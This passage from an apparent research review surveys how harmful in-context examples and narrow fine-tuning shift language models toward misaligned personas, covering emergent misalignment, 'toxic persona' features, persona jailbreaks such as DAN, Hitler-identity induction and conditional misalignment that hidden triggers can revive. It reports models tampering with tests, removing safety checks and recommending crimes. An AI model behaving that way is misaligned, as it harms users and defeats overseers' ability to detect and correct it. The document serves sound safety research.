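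Surprisingly, harmful examples had almost no effect on Gemini when they were presented as its earlier replies, without a request to imitate them. On the same 35 questions, examples inside a single message led it to give misaligned answers 53% to 68% of the time, depending on the field and layout, also without such a request. If Gemini were inferring its character from its past conduct, real earlier turns should be the best evidence. One possible reason for the difference is that models can tell when someone else has written their earlier turns. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that some frontier models often disown such turns when asked about them. Another possible reason is that a single message ending in a blank reply looks more like a pattern to complete than a new question in a conversation does.

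### Differences between models

Most of the models Liu and colleagues tested did not behave like Gemini. Grok gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after finance examples and 12.5% after examples of false beliefs, but never after the matching documents. Kimi K2.5 gave them 6.2% of the time after false-belief examples but showed almost no effect from the finance examples. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers. Older open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and most of them refused or became incoherent.

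GPT-5.5, Claude and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but the screening test was small, with 32 answers per condition. A model that gives misaligned answers 9% of the time would still give none in 32 about one time in 20. The result rules out an effect as large as Gemini's, but not one as small as Kimi's.

The screening test also contained no request to continue, and Liu and colleagues did not try that request on these three models. Other evidence suggests the request could matter. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) showed 17 frontier models a record of harmful past actions and had them choose the next action. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never chose a harmful action by default, but they nearly always did when told to stay consistent with the record. Gemini 3.1 Pro often chose a harmful action without that instruction. These choices continued the original course of action, so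 they don't show whether the models would also have treated a lonely person badly.

The effect weakened in Gemini beyond eight examples. With two to eight finance examples, about 40% of its coherent answers were misaligned. The rate fell to 27% with 16 examples and 8% with 64, as refusals became more common. Many-shot jailbreaking usually works better with longer prompts, and if every example added evidence for a bad character, the effect should have grown here too. Gemini may have treated the long run of terrible advice as an attack. But Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, so they can't separate the effect of the number of examples from that of their content or the length of the prompt.

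### Obedience or a change of character?

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following predicts their main pattern, since an obedient model will give harmful advice when asked to continue harmful advice but not when asked to continue sensible advice. More generally, Gupta and colleagues point out that the same behavior can come from following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, applying a habit such as finishing the task, or pursuing a real goal.

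Several results support the explanation that Gemini was obeying instructions rather than taking on a new persona. It rarely continued harmful turns in a real conversation unless asked to, and it continued documents just as readily when given the same request. Liu and colleagues also took prompts that pushed Gemini to continue the harmful advice, some by falsely claiming authority, and added a system message marking the text as untrusted evidence. With the user's message unchanged, misalignment fell from 40–56% to zero in all four combinations of field and attack, with 105 answers in each. They did not test attacks designed to get around the system message. If Gemini had become a different character, its usual behavior might have been harder to restore, although the system message also said that the advice was not a guide to Gemini's own conduct.

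But obedience doesn't explain which pattern the model continued. Eight answers about money could teach a rule as narrow as "recommend risky investments", which wouldn't apply to a question about loneliness. Gemini carried over something more general, like recklessness. When told to continue an assistant's earlier replies, Grok answered a question about criminal justice by recommending that society execute all criminals immediately after conviction. A model can get from bad advice in one field to answers like these only if it represents the sort of adviser who would give them.

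The two explanations are therefore compatible. The model keeps going because of the request, or a layout that implies one, and the character it infers from the examples determines what it writes. The resulting shift is global but has the same status as a role that a user assigns. To separate the two explanations further, researchers could ask the model to keep only the length and format of the earlier answers. If it still gave reckless advice to the person who had moved abroad, obedience would be a poor explanation.

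Liu and colleagues also looked for a cause inside a model. Gemini's activations are not public, so they used gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They computed a direction from the same kind of double difference as before, using average activations instead of misalignment rates. On new finance questions, harmful advice with a request to continue moved the activations further along this direction than along any of 100 random directions. The direction also worked for sports, although it came from finance prompts.

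Steering along the direction did not control the behavior. With harmful finance advice and a request to continue, the model gave misaligned answers 20.3% of the time. Subtracting the direction at three increasing strengths lowered this to 12.5%, 12.5% and 18.8%, while subtracting random directions gave rates between 6% and 22%. Adding the direction, which should have raised the rate, lowered it to 9.4%. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the direction as a correlate of the effect and don't claim that it is a cause. The failure doesn't rule out a change of character, because they tried only one direction at one layer of one model, and a character might depend on several directions or on another layer.

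### Whole characters from harmless facts

Examples can also lead a model to identify as a particular person. In 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers based on facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace, daily habits and favorite music. Each fact was harmless, and none named him. They asked the model who it was, along with five unrelated questions. With about six facts, Llama identified itself as Hitler half the time, and with 15 it did so almost always.

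At the same time, Llama's average alignment score on the unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Berczi and colleagues elsewhere report a score of only 20 to 30 with 32 facts. GPT-4.1 took on the identity almost as readily, but its score fell only to between 70 and 80. The five questions made it easy for the character to show, since they included what the model would do as ruler of the world and which historical figures it would invite to dinner. On a set of 38 questions that also covered daily life and science, Llama's score fell only from about 91 to about 74.

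These results qualify the conclusion that the effect requires harmful content. Sensible advice had no effect in Liu and colleagues' experiment because it suggested a sensible adviser, but harmless facts about a dictator suggest a dictator, and the model adds the harmful views itself. Because Llama had no harmful pattern to copy, these results are better evidence than Liu and colleagues' that a model infers a character and answers as that character would.

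The model must already have learned a lot about the character. Sturgeon and colleagues repeated the procedure with 15 historical characters and found that Llama adopted the intended identity 50.4% of the time on average after 32 facts. The rate was 80% to 100% for famous people and zero for obscure ones. Berczi and colleagues found no noticeable change of persona after up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names, which don't suggest a particular person. These limits fit the idea that a prompt selects from characters learned in pre-training.

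Fictional characters worked too, but the models' resistance depended on the character. The Terminator is a killer in the film's 1984 setting and a protector in 1995. With examples set in 1984, GPT-4.1 gave evil responses about 44% of the time after one example and 70% to 79% after more. Llama reached only about 30% with 32 examples, although it had been the more susceptible model in the Hitler experiment. With examples set in 1995, both stayed between about 2% and 8%. A model that resists one bad character may therefore adopt another, which is another reason to be cautious in interpreting the zeros for GPT-5.5 and Claude.

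Much of this is probably acting. Berczi and colleagues report early signs that the model sometimes recognizes that it is imitating someone and sometimes doesn't. Sturgeon and colleagues found that biographical examples, like role-play prompts, changed Llama's answers much more than they changed its internal signal for which statements are true. However, their average includes obscure characters that Llama never adopted, and in those cases an unchanged signal is little evidence of acting.

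A prompt can even limit the character to part of a conversation. Berczi and colleagues wrote a prompt that combined tagged facts about Hitler with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. Llama then answered as Hitler when a question carried the tag and stayed closer to the normal Assistant when it didn't. Moving the tag to the assistant's answers reversed the pattern. So a shift in character can affect answers on every subject and still depend on a small detail of format.

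### Reversing a trained character

If examples can move a model away from the Assistant, they might also bring it back. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the biographical facts and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. They then filled the prompt with answers an ordinary assistant would give, for example that it doesn't wear glasses because it has no body.

Examples in the prompt could offset a little training but not much more. After two passes of training, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the examples recovered 68% of the alignment it had lost. After five passes, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the examples recovered only 14%. If training had lowered the alignment score by 40 points, the examples would restore about 27 points after two passes and 6 after five.

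After one or two passes, the first four to eight examples of assistant answers made the model identify as Hitler more often. Berczi and colleagues suspect that the question-and-answer format resembled the training data and brought out the character before the content of the answers could counteract it.

They also trained a version that took on the character only when a tag appeared. With the tag present, it identified as Hitler 60% of the time. Examples of assistant answers that carried the tag lowered this to zero, while untagged examples raised it to 72%. Berczi and colleagues conclude that the model keeps separate estimates of its character for tagged and untagged text, and that untagged examples strengthen the separation. The rise from 60% to 72% is weak evidence for that strengthening, because a difference of that size could be chance if each figure rests on 100 answers, as in their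 other tests. The fall to zero is much clearer, and shows that good examples can correct a hidden character if they include its trigger. However, someone who doesn't know about the trigger would have no reason to include it.

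## Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful conduct that appears after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. It carries over into every new conversation, unlike the similar effect of harmful examples in a prompt. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an older model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The users in these examples had not asked for security flaws, and the assistant did not mention them. After this training, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

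This training is the clearest known case of a global shift, and some jailbreaks activate the same feature inside the model. It is not a jailbreak in the usual sense, because it contains no harmful requests for the model to comply with.

### Wrong answers in eight subjects

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper from OpenAI, repeated the experiment outside programming. The researchers used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, personal finance, car maintenance and mathematics, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong answers contained more technical detail and were harder to spot. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

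They tested the copies on the 44 questions mentioned earlier. Ten were about health, four came from vulnerable users, and two were conversation openers, such as a user saying they felt bored. Others were more leading, like the question about ruling the world. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical, so wanting more power did not count by itself.

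Training on any of the sets of wrong answers caused significant misalignment, unlike training on correct answers. After training on wrong car advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. That may partly reflect the scoring, because models trained on obviously wrong answers more often replied with satire, which the researchers classed as incoherent. The helpful-only version of GPT-4o became about as misaligned as the normal one, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing refusal training.

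In these experiments the model imitated bad answers that another model had written, and it might have learned something from their wording. The researchers therefore also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded inaccurate answers in health, law, car maintenance or programming. Many of these models became misaligned too. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written answer, so the researchers suggest that the training uses a representation of misconduct the model already has.

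### Finding the "toxic persona" feature

To look for that representation, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a set of 2.1 million. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pre-training text. They then recorded how active each feature was on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen. They steered the model with each of these and identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

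A feature's activation can rise simply because of the subject of the training data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, control for this by comparing a model trained on bad advice with one trained on good advice in the same subject. Suppose a feature for cars averages 0.9 in both models, while a feature for villainous speech averages 0.6 in the bad-advice model and 0.1 in the good-advice model. The differences are 0 and 0.5, so only the villainous speech feature remains a candidate.

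The strongest feature in GPT-4o, which the OpenAI researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters in the pre-training text. When they added it to the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. In both cases they limited the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. How much the feature rose after fine-tuning also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

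Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In Gemma 3 27B, the strongest feature responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. In Qwen2.5 7B, however, steering with the strongest feature made only 16% of answers misaligned, fewer than fine-tuning did. Features chosen at random from those that had shifted almost never caused coherent misalignment.

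Researchers have reversed the effect by strengthening some features as well as by subtracting harmful ones. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, Vetter and colleagues strengthened a feature for the assistant stating its role, and misalignment fell from 23% to under 2%. This supports the idea that the training had moved the model away from the Assistant. But removing the feature that caused the most misalignment when strengthened did not always cure the trained model, so the features that cause misalignment through steering may differ from those that cause it after training.

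### How strong is the link to jailbreaks?

As described earlier, the toxic persona feature responds more strongly to jailbreaks that ask for a persona than to other kinds. The reasoning of the o3-mini models provides a second link to jailbreaks. Before training, o3-mini's reasoning often included a reminder that it was ChatGPT. Models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes mentioned a different persona, such as a "bad boy", and some named AntiGPT or DAN, characters from well-known jailbreak prompts.

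Training a model on bad car advice and prompting it with a persona jailbreak activate the same feature, and activating that feature artificially is enough to cause broad misconduct. A persona jailbreak could therefore shift the model's persona globally by activating this feature.

That doesn't prove that real jailbreaks work this way. As noted earlier, the feature may only detect a villain in the prompt, and steering may also be far stronger than the effect of any jailbreak. A direct test would be to subtract the feature during a successful persona jailbreak and check both refusals and answers to harmless questions. The named characters are suggestive, but internet training data includes plenty of text about DAN, so the model could use the name as a label for breaking rules. The link is also weak evidence about jailbreaks that don't ask for a persona.

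### More than one kind of bad character

In the OpenAI experiments, models trained on different kinds of bad data misbehaved in different ways, which suggests that bad training doesn't always lead to the same evil character. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or violations of privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Models trained on subtly wrong answers recommended fewer illegal acts than those trained on obviously wrong ones.

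The features differed in a similar way. Several of the ten strongest concern sarcasm or satire rather than cruelty. Adding the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while adding a satire feature increased factual errors. No single feature reproduced the behavior of any of the fine-tuned models. In Gemma 2 9B, Vetter and colleagues found that the three strongest features produced fantasies of being worshipped, rigid rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilization.

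Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, had a narrower effect. The OpenAI researchers studied an o3-mini model that learned to tamper with the tests on programming problems about 80% of the time, and a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on examples of such cheating. Neither gave any misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but both became more likely to claim they had used tools they didn't have and to sabotage oversight, for example by removing safety checks to make a system faster. GPT-4o also invented more facts about events after its training. Its toxic persona feature became more active too, though less than in the broadly misaligned models.

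*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against a single character. Earlier work had found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice shared a common direction for misalignment. The paper found the same for medical and financial advice, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77 in an OLMo model, but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, whereas removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%.

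*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that the training damages the model's ability to keep characters apart, rather than shifting the Assistant toward a harmful one. The paper proposes testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original questionnaire answers under other personas. If the Assistant still became harmful, collapse would not be necessary for the effect.

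### Why the model learns the general lesson

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could reduce its training loss by learning to give bad advice only about medicine. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues showing that a general solution, giving bad advice on any subject, is much easier to reach, on measures of both efficiency and stability. This makes sense if the training data contain only bad advice, because "always give bad advice" fits the data as well as "give bad advice about medicine" and doesn't require the model to check the subject first.

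Zhang and colleagues tried to push a Qwen model toward a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice. No schedule clearly improved the model's behaviour on other questions without raising the training loss. They changed only the schedule and used one dataset, so other methods might still produce a narrow solution.

Ease of learning doesn't explain why one change affects so many subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares two explanations. One is that the model treats the bad examples as evidence about their author and revises its general picture of that author. The other is that training happens to move the weights in directions that also affect unrelated behavior.

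Nadaf looked for a general representation of the speaker in Qwen2.5 14B by having it read the same response after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in its activations had to come from the description. Nadaf repeated this in four subjects, including programming and sports, and kept the four main directions of difference in each. On a scale where 1 is complete overlap, the sets of directions overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random ones. The model had this shared structure before anyone trained it on bad advice.

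Removing the structure throughout fine-tuning on bad data lowered misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding it to the untouched model raised misalignment to as much as 45%. The first result is less decisive than it looks, because the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it had nothing to generalise.

Nadaf also spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects. Broad misalignment increased by more than the greater variety of the data could explain. This supports the first explanation, since someone who gives reckless advice about four unrelated subjects is probably reckless in general. However, these results all come from one model.

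### How unevenly the effect spreads

Even when the bad behaviour is broad, it varies from question to question. Zhang and colleagues report harmlessness scores from 73 to 99 out of 100, depending on the question. They could predict 20% to 50% of this variation from the model's activations on the questions before the harmful fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues propose that the effect fades as questions become less like the training data. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activation on each prompt was from its average activation on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another model scored the answers for evil. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that every more distant prompt received a less evil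 answer. For the original models it was close to zero. The correlation is this strong partly because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer.

They argue that emergent misalignment is therefore predictable generalization and not "an entire switch to an evil persona". For comparison, they told the original models to be evil, and the correlation averaged only −0.08. But this average combines −0.66 in OLMo with +0.69 in Gemma, so it doesn't show that distance was irrelevant in the individual models. An instruction to be evil also applies equally to every question, so there is no reason for its influence to fade with distance from training data the model never saw.

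The result counts against a complete and permanent switch to one malicious persona. It is compatible with a malicious persona that becomes more likely when a question resembles the bad training examples. In that case, a model trained on reckless medical advice might be dangerous to someone asking about a headache, a little less dangerous to someone who is lonely, and harmless to someone who wants a sentence translated.

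The form of the training data also matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by about half on average. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features and found many about villains, domination and abuse. Fine-tuning on cleaned-up versions of these human-written documents mostly made the models incoherent. Fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers based on the same documents made up to 10% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, with little loss of coherence. Questions and answers based on random documents had less than half that effect.

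One reason may be that a villainous answer to a user is evidence about the Assistant's character in a way that a story about a villain is not. That would fit another result from Zhang and colleagues, who did cause broad misalignment by fine-tuning on human-written answers from an online chemistry forum. The lowest-rated answers had the larger effect, but even the highest-rated ones caused some misalignment, so not all of the effect came from bad content.

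### Harm that nobody asked for

Training a model to comply with harmful requests also uses harmful answers, but in the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, those answers provide different evidence about what the Assistant is like. In the lock-picking example, the harmful answer most strongly supported the idea that the Assistant is obliging, because the user had asked for the information.

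Now suppose someone asks how to replace their brake pads and receives instructions that will make the brakes fail. The obliging Assistant has no more reason to do this than the careful one. Suppose each would do it 0.1% of the time, and the malicious Assistant 50% of the time. If the probabilities again start at 98% for the careful Assistant, 1.5% for the obliging one and 0.5% for the malicious one, a single such answer changes them to about 28%, less than 1% and 72%. Harm that the user didn't request suggests a character who wants to hurt people or doesn't care, whereas compliance with a harmful request mainly suggests one who says yes.

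Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. This result has not held in every model. In Nadaf's experiment, copies trained on requested insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for copies trained on unrequested insecure code.

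Some evidence also suggests that the two kinds of training leave different faults. Kabir and Tiganj rewarded answers to harmful requests, and their models then complied with harmful requests of almost every kind. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on unrequested bad financial advice and then tested it on a standard set of harmful requests. They saw no strong effect on those requests, although the model answered harmless questions badly. They mention this only briefly, but it's surprising if the model has taken on a villainous persona, which should make it willing to help with harmful requests too. Refusal seems separate enough from the rest of the persona to remain after such a change.

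Bad advice can come from ignorance as well as malice. A well-meaning but ignorant adviser could give subtly wrong instructions about brakes, but ignorance wouldn't explain why a model trained on such advice also recommends robbing a bank. It is harder to explain why training on unpopular but harmless tastes in art and music, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, also causes some emergent misalignment.

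### Inoculation prompting

If the model's character changes because the harm was unrequested, a developer could prevent the change by keeping the bad examples and adding a request for them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put a short system prompt requesting the unwanted trait before every training example, then removed it for testing. In a simple case, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When they told the model in the training prompt that it always speaks Spanish, it learned to use capitals but still answered new questions in English.

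They then used a prompt that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant while training it on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes. In all three cases, emergent misalignment fell substantially, and the model still learned the narrow behavior. The prompt worked even for the harmless tastes, which suggests that the model had somehow associated them with malice. For insecure code, a similar prompt that did not mention errors failed, so the benefit depends on what the prompt describes.

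Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure during training to change the model in general. The loss on an answer is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives it. If the model would write a piece of insecure code 1% of the time, the loss is 4.6. If the prompt raises this to 50%, the loss is 0.7, and changing the weights can reduce it much less. In terms of the persona selection model, the prompt provides another reason for the bad answer, so the answer is no longer evidence that the Assistant is malicious. The two explanations make similar predictions here, and the experiments don't clearly distinguish between them.

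### Good examples and hidden triggers

Emergent misalignment also seemed easy to undo. The OpenAI researchers took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, and the researchers considered even those ambiguous. Fine-tuning on good health advice instead reduced misaligned answers to 0.5%, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misconduct stayed above their original level.

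Rao and colleagues found that a misaligned model's quick recovery can be misleading. Their model recovered after only 40 examples of good financial advice and then resisted further training on bad advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again. The model may have learned to associate short answers with bad advice and long answers with good advice.

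Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether such remedies remove the misalignment or hide it. They asked eight standard questions in their usual form and again with a cue from the training data. When the training data was insecure code, the cue was an instruction to write the answer inside a Python template. When it was code that users had requested for teaching, the cue was a statement that the answer was for a class. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

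| Training | Model | Usual form | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chats | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chats | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1 | 43.3 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Near 0 | 0.4 |
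| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0 | 7.1 |

Later training on ordinary chats removed nearly all the misalignment, even with the cue, whereas mixing ordinary chats into the same training set mostly hid it. In a mixed set, "always behave badly" no longer fits the data, so the model has to learn when to behave badly, and the format of the question is an easy sign to use. The OpenAI researchers may have seen an early stage of this. In their mixtures, the toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although answers to the 44 questions showed no misalignment until the share was much higher.

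Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, in which a narrow cue triggers broad misconduct. A model trained on a mixture in which only the fish recipes were poisonous gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests from someone bored on a fishing trip, and to none from someone bored on a road trip. Such a model would pass the loneliness test unless the prompt mentioned the sea.

Inoculation prompting has the same weakness, because the prompt can become the cue. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls it the leading defense against emergent misalignment but notes that restoring the prompt or using a paraphrase brings the misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues found that much less similar prompts can also bring it back. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with a prompt asking it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing.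 Most of the trained models almost never identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the training prompt. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

These triggers are hard to guess from their meaning, but they may not be random. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when their activations were closer to the inoculation prompt's. Similarity of activations predicted this better than similarity of wording.

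Conditional misalignment was weaker when the training was more like the reinforcement learning that developers use. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for false answers. When the same prompt was present at test time, 21.6% of the model's answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind each false answer in the training data lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, though part of that drop came from the format alone. The reasoning often explained that the user wanted a wrong answer, which made the request explicit in the training data.
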